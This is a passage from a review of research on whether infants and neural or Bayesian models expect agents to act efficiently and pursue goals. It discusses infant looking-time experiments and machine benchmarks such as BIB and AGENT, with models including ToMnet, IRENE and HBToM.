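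An infant with no idea of goals would behave like this. So would an infant who thinks the person has a goal but cannot tell whether it is the teddy bear or the spot on the left, since every reach so far fits both. Woo and colleagues separated these possibilities by showing infants reaches that fit only one of the two goals. They showed 24 infants a person who reached for the same toy in two different places. These infants then looked longer when the person reached for a different toy (13.2 seconds) than when the person reached for the original toy in a third place (9.5 seconds). Another 24 infants saw a person reach for the same place whichever of two toys was there. They looked longer when the person reached somewhere else (13.2 seconds against 7.3).

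A further experiment tested whether those infants had only learned the path of the arm. The person changed seats before the test, which made every path new, and infants still looked longer at a reach to a new place. Infants formed no such expectation when a person's hand merely fell onto a toy, which makes it less likely that they were just keeping track of which toy was touched.

On this evidence, three-month-olds give objects and places roughly equal weight in P(goal), and older infants favour objects. The comparison is flawed because the pandemic moved the research from the laboratory to video calls after the first experiment. The difference between the results for ambiguous reaches and for reaches that followed one toy was also only just significant. But the later experiments agree with each other, and they change the interpretation of the original mittens result. Untrained infants who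 fail Woodward's test may understand that the person has a goal and lack only the assumption that hands reach for objects.

### Pooling the evidence on prereaching infants

Liu and Almeida (2022), in *Knowing before doing*, reanalysed the looking times of 650 infants from 30 conditions in eight papers. They call this a mega-analysis because it uses each infant's data, whereas a meta-analysis usually combines published averages. After controlling for age, they found that infants' looking was most strongly affected by whether the action they watched had a visible effect on contact and whether the person's behaviour left any doubt about the goal. Both mattered more than practice with the mittens.

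The estimates in Liu and Almeida's *Supplemental Materials for the manuscript Knowing before doing* suggest a less sharp contrast. In the efficiency tests, a visible effect on contact added about 2.2 seconds to infants' extra looking at the unexpected reach, and mittens practice added about 1.8 seconds. The margins of error overlap heavily, so practice may matter about as much as a visible effect. In the goal tests, clear evidence of the goal added about 3.4 seconds, while practice added about 1 second, an amount not distinguishable from zero.

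The data behind these figures are thin. All 12 efficiency conditions came from the studies by Skerry and Liu and their colleagues, both of which Spelke co-wrote. Only three of the 18 goal conditions, with 60 infants between them, gave clear evidence of the goal, and two of those were early versions of Woo and colleagues' experiments. When Liu and Almeida let the effects vary more freely between experiments and papers, none was clearly above zero, although that model fitted the data worse. The mega-analysis does support the limited conclusion that practice in reaching helps infants in these tests, but that other things can help too.

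### What a three-month-old has already seen

Infants who pass these tests cannot have learned about reaching from their own successful reaches, but they may have learned by watching. An infant who is awake for eight hours a day has had about 850 waking hours by the age of 107 days, the average in Liu and colleagues' study. For many of those hours, the infant is around people who repeatedly reach for bottles, blankets and the infant. Goodman and colleagues' simulated learner needed far less data to find an abstract theory, so an infant could plausibly learn a general rule about reaching in three months. Liu and colleagues say that their experiments cannot rule this out.

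Older infants also apply the efficiency expectation to things they have never seen. The review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes an experiment in which infants of six to eight months saw an arm unnecessarily move objects out of its way or snake around an obstacle as no human arm could. They looked longer when the arm moved objects unnecessarily. *Teleological Stance* (Wik, 2021), a student thesis that reviews this literature, describes a study in which infants of six and a half months attributed goals to a moving box, as long as it took detours on both sides.

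These results are evidence against the idea that infants memorise how particular limbs move. They do not show that the expectation is innate, because an infant who had learned an abstract rule by watching people would also apply it to boxes and impossible arms.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers takes "innate" to mean "unlearned". In *Innateness in Mind*, he adds a third kind of evidence besides natural selection and early appearance, which is that the knowledge appears in people everywhere. The three-month-olds show the expectation early, but they had already been awake for 850 hours, so it is hard to argue that they had little chance to learn it. A newborn who failed an efficiency test might still acquire the expectation later without learning it, because, as Carruthers notes, some unlearned knowledge may appear only as the brain matures.

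### Newborns and newly hatched chicks

Newborns have had little chance to learn by watching. According to the review *When shapes are more than shapes*, babies are born with a tendency to look at faces, eyes and *biological motion*, the way living bodies move. Within a couple of days of birth, they also turn towards simple shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed. Researchers attribute this to a rudimentary system below the cortex, which develops further over the next few years. Newborns also prefer watching one object appear to set another in motion to watching similar events that don't look causal.

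Even a two-day-old infant has seen people, and nobody can raise an infant without that experience. With chicks, researchers can control everything the animal sees from hatching. This method, *controlled rearing*, also lets them compare animals with machines given the same visual experience. Chicks imprint, which means they become attached to a conspicuous object they see early in life and follow it. Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara (2010) found that newly hatched chicks prefer objects that move by themselves and cause other objects to move. Since the chicks had no earlier experience of such events, the preference is very probably unlearned.

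A preference of this kind is much less than a rational-agent prior. An animal can turn towards anything that starts moving by itself without knowing where it is going or which route it should take. A newborn would have to pass something like the jumping-circle test to show that it expects agents to act efficiently. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no one had even shown that newborns of any species attribute causal powers to agents.

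The preference could still help an infant learn the rest. An infant who keeps looking at self-moving things will see many more examples of agents pursuing goals than one who looks evenly around the room. Liu and colleagues connect this to Shimon Ullman's model of learning about hands and gaze, which started from a similar bias. Taken alone, the newborn evidence best supports Ullman's position, because studies of newborns and chicks have found the sort of attentional bias he proposes and have not found an expectation about efficiency.

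### Rival readings of the looking times

Liu, Spelke and their colleagues think that infants have abstract concepts of cause, cost and goal before they can act on objects, and that these concepts guide what they later learn from their own actions. This explains why a change in the ball, which has nothing to do with the infant's own skill, can replace practice with the mittens. It also explains why mittens-trained infants attribute goals to another person only if that person wears the same mittens and touches the same toys, which would be odd if the infants had just acquired a general concept of a goal. Liu and colleagues suggest that the mittens reduce picking something up to an event in which contact has an immediate effect.

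On Woodward's account, infants start from their own actions and extend what they learn to other people. Much of the wider evidence fits this. Six-month-olds who grasp well, for instance, predict the goals of other people's reaches better than clumsier infants of the same age. But *The sticky mittens paradigm*, a critical review, points out that most of this evidence is descriptive or correlational, and skilled graspers may be ahead in other ways too. The training experiments are also open to another interpretation. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026) note in *Exploring infant action processing* that an infant who handles a toy also gets new information about cause and effect, and that this information, rather than the movement itself, may be what helps.

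Woo and colleagues also object that if infants begin with only sensations of light, sound and movement, it is unclear how they come to understand their own goals, let alone anyone else's. A defender of Woodward's view could answer that infants can feel whether they get what they want, even from actions they have mastered by three months, such as sucking and looking. The studies of prereaching infants show that understanding goals does not require skilled reaching, but they do not rule out that it depends on other first-person experience.

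Experience of acting seems to matter for judging which action is efficient. *Children do not distinguish efficient from inefficient actions during observation* reports an experiment in which preschoolers and adults watched someone grasp a hammer to pound a peg. Adults' eye movements, pupil size and brain activity all showed that they noticed whether the grip was efficient. None of these measures showed this in the preschoolers, who are at an age when planning such a grip is difficult. This need not contradict the infant studies, because an observer can expect people to take the easiest option without knowing which grip is easiest. An efficient grip is much harder to recognise than a short path across an empty table.

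Bai, Hafri and colleagues (2025), in *Core Perception*, propose that infants see many of these things without needing to reason about them. They argue that adult vision represents the same properties of objects that infants are sensitive to, such as solidity and causal interaction, and does so quickly, automatically and largely unaffected by what the viewer believes. Their most detailed evidence concerns physical objects, but they argue that the pattern extends to number, geometry and the social world. If they are right about agents, a needless detour may look wrong to an infant in the way that a visual illusion persists even for someone who knows it is an illusion. Spelke instead places core knowledge between perception and explicit belief.

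This proposal differs from the older complaint that infants in these experiments simply look at whatever is visually new. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) tested that complaint on 76 studies of how infants aged 3 to 12 months understand objects and agents. It measured how much longer infants looked at an unexpected event than at an expected one, and how much their looking recovered when they saw something visually new but expected. The two effects were about the same size but depended on different factors. The response to visual novelty was larger in studies that let infants watch until they lost interest, and the response to unexpected events was smaller in older infants. Visual novelty alone therefore does not explain the results well, but sophisticated perception still could, because a visual system that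 registers inefficiency would produce the same looking times as a concept of cost.

The core-perception account also does not settle whether infants learn to see this way. If the account is right, a machine might not need a separate part that reasons about goals, because its vision system could show the efficiency expectation on its own.

### How well the findings replicate

The evidence for the efficiency expectation is fairly strong in infants towards the end of the first year, and weaker at three months. Wik's meta-analysis of 15 papers with 1,020 infants found an effect of 0.43 standard deviations when infants had first seen an agent act efficiently, and about zero in the control conditions. Journals seem to have favoured positive results, so the true effect is probably smaller. For unexpected events in general, Kunin and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.29 standard deviations, or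 about two seconds of extra looking, with mixed evidence of the same bias. The key result at three months has one preregistered replication, by the laboratory that first found it.

Large multi-laboratory studies of related abilities have had discouraging results. *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019) followed up a report that 11-month-olds look ahead to the object a hand has reached for before, and found that infants anticipated the hand's path instead. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) found that 521 toddlers anticipated goal-directed actions in pilot studies, but did not distinguish between an agent who knew something and one who did not. In *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, a study across 37 laboratories, only 49% of 567 infants preferred a character who helped another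 up a hill over one who got in the way. None of these studies repeated the circle experiment or the three-month-olds' reaching test, but they are a reason to be cautious about single-laboratory results with 20 infants per group.

### What infants can tell us about machines

If infants do start life expecting efficient action, then evolution is one way to produce an observer with a rational-agent prior. Shari Liu, quoted in the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines' *What do infants know about actions they cannot yet perform?*, suggests that infants may learn fast because they start with "a few initial hypotheses about the physical and psychological world", which experience then enriches. Such a head start in infants would be a reason to try giving machines similar hypotheses, but it would not show that machines need them, because machines can learn from sources that three-month-olds can't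 use, such as text.

If infants instead learn the expectation by watching, they do so in less than a thousand hours, perhaps helped by newborns' attraction to things that move by themselves. Designers can use this figure to judge how efficiently a network learns. A network that learned the expectation from a hundred times as much video would show that it can be learned, but not that the network had learned it as infants do.

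The three-month-olds in Woo and colleagues' study seemed ready to attribute a goal to a reach but had no fixed idea of what people reach for. This suggests that a designer who wants to copy infants should build in only the assumption that agents pursue goals by short routes. The machine would then learn from each agent's behaviour whether that agent was after objects, places or something else.

Looking times cannot show whether infants think an agent *wants* the thing it approaches, because of Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair. This applies even to the ten-month-olds who seemed to infer how much an agent valued each object, since the study tested whether they expected the agent to choose the object it had worked harder for.

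## Neural networks trained from scratch on simple agents

If observation is enough to learn to expect agents to act rationally, a network with no built-in expectations about agents should learn this from many examples of their behaviour. Since 2018 several groups have tested this with small networks and simple agents, mostly coloured shapes that move around a grid. The researchers know everything the network was trained on, but they can never know everything an infant has seen.

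### ToMnet

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) described ToMnet, a DeepMind network that most later work in this area builds on. The paper contrasted ToMnet with inverse planning, in which a programmer writes the planner by hand. ToMnet has to learn both what agents are like in general and how to draw conclusions about a particular one.

It consists of three networks. The first takes recordings of one agent's past behaviour, compresses each recording into a short list of numbers (a vector), and adds the vectors up. The second does much the same for what the agent has done so far in the current scene. The third uses both vectors and the current scene to predict the agent's next move, the object it will end up with and the squares it will visit. Training adjusts all three networks together to make these predictions more accurate across many agents. The design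 contains no goals, costs or planning.

Rabinowitz and colleagues describe the result in Bayesian terms. ToMnet's weights are the same for every agent and act as a prior, while the vector for a particular agent acts as a posterior, the prior updated by that agent's behaviour. They first tested this on agents that had no goals and moved at random, each with its own habits, such as nearly always going left. ToMnet's predictions came close to those of an ideal Bayesian observer. A network trained on one population predicted new agents from that population better than agents from another, so the prior it had learned described the agents it was trained on.

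The researchers then gave the agents goals. Each agent valued four objects differently, received a small penalty for every step, and took the best route a planning program could compute. Before it had any recordings of a new agent, ToMnet predicted that the agent would move out of corners and take the only object it could reach. The researchers also trained a version on a population in which a fifth of the agents received a large penalty for moving and so usually took whatever was nearest. If an agent had gone a long way for an object, this network predicted that it would do so again from anywhere on the grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object, the network predicted with less confidence that it would choose the same one next time. Ten-month-olds seem to reason about effort in a similar way.

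ToMnet learned a rational-agent prior from behaviour alone, but under easy conditions. Every agent with a goal was an optimal planner, and ToMnet received the positions of walls and objects directly, so it did not have to find them in an image. The test agents also came from the same population as the training agents. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, point out that this makes it hard to tell how abstract a network's knowledge is.

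### Eight videos and a test

Gandhi and colleagues designed BIB so that a network could not pass by repeating what it had learned in training. Each episode starts with eight short familiarisation videos in which an agent behaves consistently, followed by a test video with either an expected or an unexpected ending. As in the circle experiment, the unexpected ending usually looks more like the earlier videos. A network passes an episode if its prediction error is higher for the unexpected ending, so guessing would score 50%.

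The table lists the six tasks as Stojnić and colleagues gave them to 11-month-olds. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a difference in looking time at least as large as the one they found. By convention, psychologists count a result as reliable if this figure is below .05.

| Task | The eight videos | Unexpected ending | Infants (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Agent goes to the same one of two objects, always in about the same place | Objects have swapped places and the agent goes to the old place | .049 |
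| Multi-agent | Agent goes to the same one of two objects, in varying places | The same agent, and not a newcomer, goes to the other object | .071 |
| Inaccessible goal | As in the multi-agent task | Agent goes to the other object although it could reach its usual one | .891 |
| Efficient agent | Agent goes around obstacles to an object | Obstacles have moved or gone and the agent takes its old path | .008 |
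| Inefficient agent | Agent takes the same detours with no obstacles in the way | Agent still takes a needless detour | .119 |
| Instrumental action | Agent uses a key to remove a barrier around an object | Agent fetches the key when it does not need it | .853 |

Fifty-eight infants watched at home over video calls, in 288 sessions. They succeeded on the goal-directed and efficient-agent tasks, as a separate group of 26 infants had in an earlier experiment. On the other four tasks, they did not look reliably longer at either ending. In the multi-agent task, they tended to look longer at the ending meant to be expected, perhaps because it was the only one with a new character. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that infants may have failed the inaccessible-goal task because the obstacles had moved, which made the scene look like a different place. In the instrumental task, they may not have understood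 what the key did.

For networks, BIB also includes 28,000 training episodes, far more than the eight videos an infant sees. These cover four simpler situations and all end as expected, so the training data contain no odd behaviour. In the first, an agent moves around barriers to reach a single object. In the second, it repeatedly chooses one of two objects right beside it. In the third, a new agent replaces the original partway through, and in the fourth, the agent uses a key to let itself out of an enclosure. To pass the goal-directed test, a network has to combine the first two situations, because the agent in the test both prefers one object and has to travel some distance.

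### The first networks learned efficiency but not preference

Gandhi and colleagues trained three main networks modelled on ToMnet, two to predict the agent's next move and one to predict the next frame of the video. All three did well on the training tasks, and they scored between 93% and almost 100% on tests of whether an efficient agent would keep taking short paths.

On the goal-directed task, two of the networks scored 48%, which is no better than guessing. In about 70% of trials they predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, regardless of which object it had chosen before. The third scored 26%, far enough below chance to show that it had learned to predict that the agent would return to the same place.

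The networks learned from examples that agents are efficient, which is innate knowledge in Spelke's theory, but failed to learn agents' preferences for objects, which, on that theory, infants have to learn. This is the reverse of what the theory might lead one to expect. It happened because every agent in the training videos took short paths, so a network could learn efficiency as a fact about all agents. To learn a preference, a network has to extract a new fact about each agent from the familiarisation videos, and only one of the four training tasks rewarded it for using those videos at all.

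The networks also learned a less abstract idea of efficiency than infants seem to have. Infants expect circles, boxes and even arms that move in impossible ways to act efficiently. The network that predicted video frames did almost as well with shapes it had not seen before. But when Gandhi and colleagues trained and tested it on the same scenes drawn in three dimensions, its scores on the two main efficiency tests fell from over 99% to 66% and 75%. They think it had trouble following movement in depth.

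Stojnić and colleagues compared the same kinds of network with infants on all six tasks. They put the infants' looking times and the networks' prediction errors on a common scale and measured each network's distance from the infants, which ranged from 0.297 to 0.492. A hypothetical observer that was never surprised was closer to the infants than any network, at 0.143.

This comparison, which the researchers had not planned in advance, is weaker evidence against the networks than it sounds. Infants showed no reliable surprise on four of the six tasks, so an observer with no expectations was bound to come close to matching them. The measure also penalises a network whose expectations are correct but stronger than the infants', as these networks' expectations about efficient agents were. Even a network that confidently passed all six tasks would probably have scored worse than the observer with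 no expectations. The goal-directed task gives clearer evidence of a difference, because infants passed it and the networks did not.

### What a different architecture changed

In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions*, Hein and Diepold (2023) trained a *transformer* on BIB's training videos. A transformer compares each part of its input with the other parts, which makes it easier to match an object in the test video with the same object in an earlier video. The network had about 770,000 adjustable parameters, while the two earlier networks that predicted moves each had more than 920,000. It scored 80.8% on the goal-directed task.

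The earlier failures therefore did not show that a network cannot learn preferences from these videos. In *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024) also trained a transformer on BIB's videos and some new ones of their own, and it scored 73.7%. Neither design includes anything about goals.

To save memory, Hein and Diepold's network kept only the three patches of each frame that had changed most since the previous one. Little besides the agent moves in these videos, so this step often picked out the agent for the network. This bias toward movement resembles the one in Shimon Ullman's model of learning about hands. The result gives some support to Ullman's position, although nobody has tested how well the network does without this step.

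Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, used a network called IRENE, which receives a graph of each frame instead of an image. The graph is made from the data files that come with BIB. It lists every item with its type, position, colour and shape, and records how the items are arranged relative to one another. The input therefore already identifies the agent, whereas infants and the video networks have to infer which item it is.

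| Task | First three networks | Hein and Diepold | Li and colleagues | IRENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 26–48% | 81% | 74% | 49% |
| Multi-agent | 48–50% | 49% | 50% | 75% |
| Inaccessible goal | 74–82% | 86% | 79% | 86% |
| Efficient agent, old path | 93–99% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Inefficient agent | 50–74% | 34% | 80% | 86% |
| Key, when a barrier may block the object | 47–63% | 64% | 21% | 84% |

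No network does well on every task. IRENE was the first trained network to do better than chance on the multi-agent task, scoring 74.9%, but it scored only 48.5% on the goal-directed task.

This combination is odd because the multi-agent task is meant to test whether an observer connects a preference with a particular agent, and it is hard to see how a network could do that if it often fails to detect the preference. One explanation is that the goal-directed videos tie each object to a place, which could mislead the network, while the multi-agent videos do not. But a network can also pass the multi-agent task if, for any reason, its prediction error is higher for a familiar agent than for a newcomer. Bortoletto and colleagues tested a version of IRENE whose graphs linked only adjacent items. It scored 98% on the multi-agent task, but only 50% on the goal-directed task and 32% when an efficient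 agent's obstacles moved. A network with those scores had probably not learned to connect preferences with particular agents.

Hein and Diepold examined the frames their network predicted to see what it had learned. In the instrumental task, it often predicted that the agent's first step would be to the key, even when the key was far away. It also predicted that the barrier would vanish towards the end of the video, although the agent had not used the key. In the training videos, the key was always next to the agent, and the barrier was always gone by the time the agent reached its goal, so the network had learned when these things happen but not what causes them. The transformer that Li and colleagues trained made a similar mistake and scored 21% when it had to judge whether the agent needed the key.

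### Which examples the networks needed

Bortoletto and colleagues also trained IRENE on every combination of the four training tasks. With all four, its average score was 75.1%. Leaving out only the task with the key made almost no difference (75.4%), but every other omission lowered the average. The multi-agent score fell by 19 to 26 points, to roughly chance, in 12 of the 14 smaller combinations.

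For the rational-agent prior, the most informative version of IRENE is the one trained only on agents choosing between two objects right beside them. Its efficiency score dropped by 39 points, to about 56%. The architecture was unchanged, so IRENE's expectation that agents take short paths must have come mostly from its training examples. That expectation therefore doesn't have to be built in, at least in this small world.

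Training can also make the expectation too rigid. Gandhi and colleagues tested this by showing networks two needless detours, one by an agent that had always been efficient and one by an agent that never had been. They count a network as correct if it rates the efficient agent's detour as more surprising. Two of the first networks scored 50% and 57%, so they treated the two agents much alike. No training video showed an inefficient agent, so nothing in training taught the networks that agents differ in efficiency. ToMnet, which was trained on mixed populations, could use agents' past behaviour to distinguish different kinds of agent.

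It is unclear whether infants would pass this test. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect even a previously inefficient agent to be efficient in a new place, because infants' reactions to previously efficient and previously inefficient agents did not differ reliably (p = .484). But the infants' surprise at the inefficient agent was not reliable by itself, so they may have had no expectation about it. Later authors have interpreted these data in opposite ways. Hein and Diepold suggest that their network's score of 34% is closer to infants' behavior than a high score would be, while Bortoletto and colleagues say that IRENE, which scored 86%, is most like infants on this test.

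### Beliefs and helpers

Li and colleagues added eight tasks with several agents, along with twelve kinds of training video. In one pair of tasks, an agent's goal object moves from one room to another, and the agent either sees the move or is away. Their transformer scored 97.5% when the agent had seen the move and 2.4% when it had not. The model almost always predicted that the agent would go where the object really was.

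ToMnet had passed a similar test. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it on agents that could see only a few squares around them, while ToMnet itself saw the whole grid. When objects swapped places out of an agent's sight, ToMnet predicted that the agent would go back to where it had last seen its object. It did this even if its training had included no swaps. The agents' limited sight had affected their behaviour throughout training, so ToMnet had to take it into account to predict them well. Li and colleagues suspect that their network never understood that walls can block an agent's view. The two results probably differ more because of the training worlds than because of whether learning can produce an understanding of false beliefs.

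On the other new tasks, the transformer did little better than chance or worse. It scored 60.7% at predicting that an agent would approach another that had helped it, 58.3% at predicting that an agent would avoid one that had hindered it, and 40.8% on a version of Woodward's test in which a shape moved by itself towards one of two objects. Yet it was good at predicting the next frame, the task it had been trained on. Its error was about a fifth of the average difference between consecutive frames. A network can get nearly every pixel right and still be wrong about where the agent is going, because the agent takes up so little of the picture.

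Some of these tasks may also require networks to do more than infants can, since the large multi-laboratory studies of knowledge and helping had discouraging results. Li and colleagues did not test infants on the new videos.

In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, Wang and Wang (2025) trained small language models on short stories in which people move objects between containers. In training, the models answered only first-order questions, such as where Oliver thinks an object is. The researchers then asked them second-order questions, such as where Oliver thinks Jack thinks it is. Guessing among the three containers would be right 33% of the time. Their main model got between 56% and 79% of the second-order questions right, depending on how complicated the stories were, and between 46% and 69% of third-order ones. The largest model, with 1.1 billion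 parameters, scored above 80% on both.

These results show that a network can apply what it has learned about beliefs to harder questions without a separate component for them. It is less certain how well the network understood those questions, because Oliver's belief about Jack's belief is often the same as Jack's belief, and a model that ignored Oliver would also beat random guessing. The training data also included the correct answer to every question about what someone believed, so the researchers supplied the concept of belief through examples, and the models did not discover it by watching behaviour.

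### From failed networks to built-in knowledge

Supporters of built-in structure can point out that infants handled the goal-directed task after eight videos, while the first networks failed it after 28,000 training episodes. They can also cite a Bayesian model with a built-in planner, which gets nearly all of the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB) right.

But an 11-month-old infant has already been awake for more than 2,500 hours, while the networks had seen only shapes on a grid. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge this and allow networks to have other training or built-in knowledge before being tested on BIB. Until researchers train a network on experience as varied as an infant's, its failure could be due to narrow training rather than a lack of innate structure.

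Researchers can also help a network without building in a theory of agents. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) cites the failures on BIB as a reason to change the order of learning. Infants learn simple concepts first and build on them, whereas most networks learn a whole task at once. Li and colleagues recommend both more realistic training data and built-in biases. They warn that Bayesian models may do well on artificial tests partly because the designers of the models and the tests made similar assumptions.

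A perfect score on BIB would show that a network behaves as the benchmark's designers think a sensible observer should, but not that it resembles an 11-month-old, since 11-month-olds fail most of the tasks. A better test of infant-like learning would be whether a network does well and badly on the same tasks as infants after a similar amount of experience.

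## Models with a rational planner built in

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) presents HBToM, the model that gets nearly all of BIB right. The researchers wrote its assumptions about agents by hand and used none of the benchmark's 28,000 training episodes. They also built in other knowledge, and some of the best scores depend more on that than on the assumption that agents are rational. HBToM's success where trained networks fail is therefore weaker evidence for building in that assumption than it appears.

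### From eight videos to an expectation

In HBToM, each agent has two lasting traits. Its preferences give the probability that it will choose each object as its goal, and its efficiency is the β of the Boltzmann formula. In each video, the agent picks a goal according to its preferences and moves towards it, with more or fewer mistakes depending on β. To work out how good each move is, the program uses the A* search algorithm to find the shortest route to the goal, where a straight step has length 1 and a diagonal step has length √2. The program then uses Bayes' rule to infer the agent's goal and traits from its moves.

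The program's prior over the agent's preferences is a *Dirichlet distribution*, which works like a tally of choices. With a red and a blue object, it starts as Dirichlet(1, 1), as if the agent had already chosen each object once, so the expected chance that the agent chooses red is 1/2. Each time the agent chooses an object, the program adds 1 to that object's count. After eight videos in which the agent goes to the blue object, the distribution is Dirichlet(1, 9), and the expected chance of red is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

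HBToM therefore starts the test video with a probability of 0.9 on blue and 0.1 on red. Its first measure of surprise is the largest shift in these probabilities during the video. The shift is about 0.1 if the agent heads for blue, whose probability rises to nearly 1, and about 0.9 if it heads for red. The same measure handles the multi-agent task, because a newcomer starts with even odds and going to red shifts them by only about 0.5.

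The program estimates an agent's efficiency in a similar way, using five possible values of β between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two moves, one of which makes its journey 2 units longer. It picks the better move 83% of the time if β = 0.8 and 60% of the time if β = 0.2. After ten good moves in a row, an observer who started with even odds between these two values should favour the higher one by about 27 to 1. HBToM's second measure of surprise is how much the observer's estimate of β changes. A needless detour by this agent would change the estimate considerably, while the same detour by an agent that had always wandered would change it much less.

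All five values of β are positive, so the program excludes the reversed agents in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which act against their own goals.

HBToM's third measure is how badly the whole model explains any single step, whatever the agent's goal and efficiency. A small classifier turns each measure into a plausibility rating between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies the three ratings. An ending that is very surprising on any one measure therefore gets a low overall rating.

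### Which assumptions earn the scores

HBToM scored between 94.9% and 99.7% across the BIB tasks. For each task, the table compares HBToM's score with the best score by any network trained on BIB and lists the built-in assumption that seems most relevant.

| Task | Relevant assumption in HBToM | HBToM | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Goals are objects, and agents have lasting preferences | 99.7% | 81% |
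| Multi-agent | Each agent has its own preferences | 99.2% | 75% |
| Inaccessible goal | Agents rule out objects they cannot reach | 99.7% | 86% |
| Efficient agent, old path | Agents tend to take cheap routes | 94.9% | 99% |
| Inefficient agent | Agents differ in efficiency | 96.6% | 86% |
| Key, when a barrier may block the object | Keys remove barriers | 99.7% | 84% |

The planner gave HBToM no advantage on the most direct test of the efficiency expectation, in which a previously efficient agent repeats its old path after the obstacles have moved or gone. The networks had learned from examples that agents take short routes, and some did slightly better than HBToM, which assumes it. One possible reason is that HBToM converts the smooth paths of BIB's agents into steps on a grid, which loses some precision, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge.

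The planner is not essential for the goal-directed task either. The eight familiarisation videos show the agent arriving at its object, so a program without a planner could keep the same tally. It would still have to assume that goals are objects. If HBToM gave equal weight to objects and places, both endings would be equally surprising under the model after the objects swapped places, as they were for the untrained three-month-olds in Woo and colleagues' study. HBToM thus starts with an assumption that, in Spelke's theory, infants have to learn.

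For the key task, HBToM's programmers specified what keys and locks do, which Hein and Diepold's network never learned from its training videos. Assumptions about efficiency help most with inefficient agents, because HBToM can represent how efficient a particular agent is, while the first networks had no chance to learn this in training.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did not test versions of HBToM with parts removed, so it is hard to be more exact. They planned to compare the three measures of surprise in later work and expected that no single measure would be enough.

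### Is HBToM comparable with a trained network?

Bortoletto and colleagues, who built the network IRENE, declined to compare their results with HBToM's. They objected that HBToM makes strong assumptions and uses its own definition of surprise. HBToM measures surprise with classifiers rather than prediction error, and its designers tuned those classifiers on synthetic episodes similar to the test.

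Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made these 220 synthetic episodes because BIB's training set has no surprising endings to tune against. They also set the classifier for the third measure by hand, since the synthetic episodes might not match the real test. The objection is fair because the networks had no comparable help.

The tuning probably explains little of HBToM's lead, though. BIB tests only which of two endings is more surprising, and each classifier always gives a lower rating to a larger surprise, so the weights can change the answer only when the three measures disagree about which ending is more surprising. The three classifiers also have only six adjustable numbers in total, too few to store much about how agents behave.

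HBToM also had the advantage, as did IRENE, of reading the position and identity of everything in the scene from BIB's data files instead of having to interpret the video. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that a variant of HBToM that extracted this information from 3D scenes did about as well on another version of the benchmark. Perception may therefore not be a serious obstacle for a built-in planner in such simple scenes.

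### AGENT

A second benchmark, *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021), allows a closer comparison because a built-in planner and a neural network received the same information about each scene. It contains 8,400 animations in which a sphere, cone or cube moves around a 3D world with walls, ramps, platforms and gaps in the floor. The four scenarios come from experiments with infants, and the co-authors include Spelke, Liu and Tomer Ullman.

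| Scenario | What the observer sees first | Surprising ending |
|---|---|---|
| Goal preferences | Agent goes to one of two objects | Agent goes to the other object |
| Action efficiency | Agent gets past an obstacle to reach an object | Agent makes the same detour when it no longer needs to, or passes through a wall |
| Unobserved constraints | Agent jumps or swerves behind a screen | Screen falls and reveals nothing that justifies the detour |
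| Cost-reward trade-offs | Agent overcomes a harder obstacle for one object than for the other | Agent chooses the object for which it made less effort |

Each scenario has two to five types of trial, 13 in all, which differ in where the obstacles are and how hard they are to overcome. The variety is meant to expose observers that rely on a simple cue. As in BIB, the training trials all end as expected.

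Shu and colleagues asked 300 people to rate how surprising the endings were. The average rating was always higher for the surprising ending. A single person's ratings put the two endings in the right order 91% of the time.

### BIPaCK and its physics engine

Shu and colleagues' planner, BIPaCK (Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge), receives the position, size and colour of everything in the scene, with each thing labelled as an agent, object or obstacle. It then rebuilds the scene in a physics engine, a program that simulates how things move and collide. The copy is crude, with cubes for obstacles and spheres for everything else.

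BIPaCK then guesses physical properties of the world, such as the strength of gravity, along with how much reward the agent gets from each object and how much it dislikes using force. For each set of guesses, a planner finds the path that best balances reward against effort. BIPaCK gives more weight to guesses whose planned paths are close to the path the agent took. For example, if an agent climbs a medium wall to reach one object but not to reach the other, BIPaCK favours guesses in which the first object gives more reward. Its surprise score for a test video is the average distance between the predicted paths and the observed path.

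The neural network in the comparison, ToMnet-G, extends DeepMind's ToMnet. It receives the same scene descriptions as BIPaCK and learns to predict the agent's path, but it has no planner or physics engine. When Shu and colleagues trained both models on every type of trial, BIPaCK scored .96 and ToMnet-G scored .90, which is about what a single person scores.

BIPaCK and ToMnet-G scored very differently on trials unlike those in training. In one test, the researchers left out one type of trial, trained on the other types in that scenario, and tested on the missing type. BIPaCK scored .94 and ToMnet-G .65, where guessing would score .5. In another test, they left out a whole scenario and trained on the other three. BIPaCK again scored .94, and ToMnet-G scored .71.

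### The shortcut in ToMnet-G

ToMnet-G's high score on familiar trials was partly misleading. In two of the four types of preference trial, the object the agent likes less is behind a harder obstacle in the test video, so the agent's expected path always leads away from that obstacle. Shu and colleagues found that ToMnet-G used this cue to predict the path, when it should have used the agent's earlier behavior. It scored 1.0 on those two types, but only .57 and .67 on the other two, where both objects are equally hard to reach.

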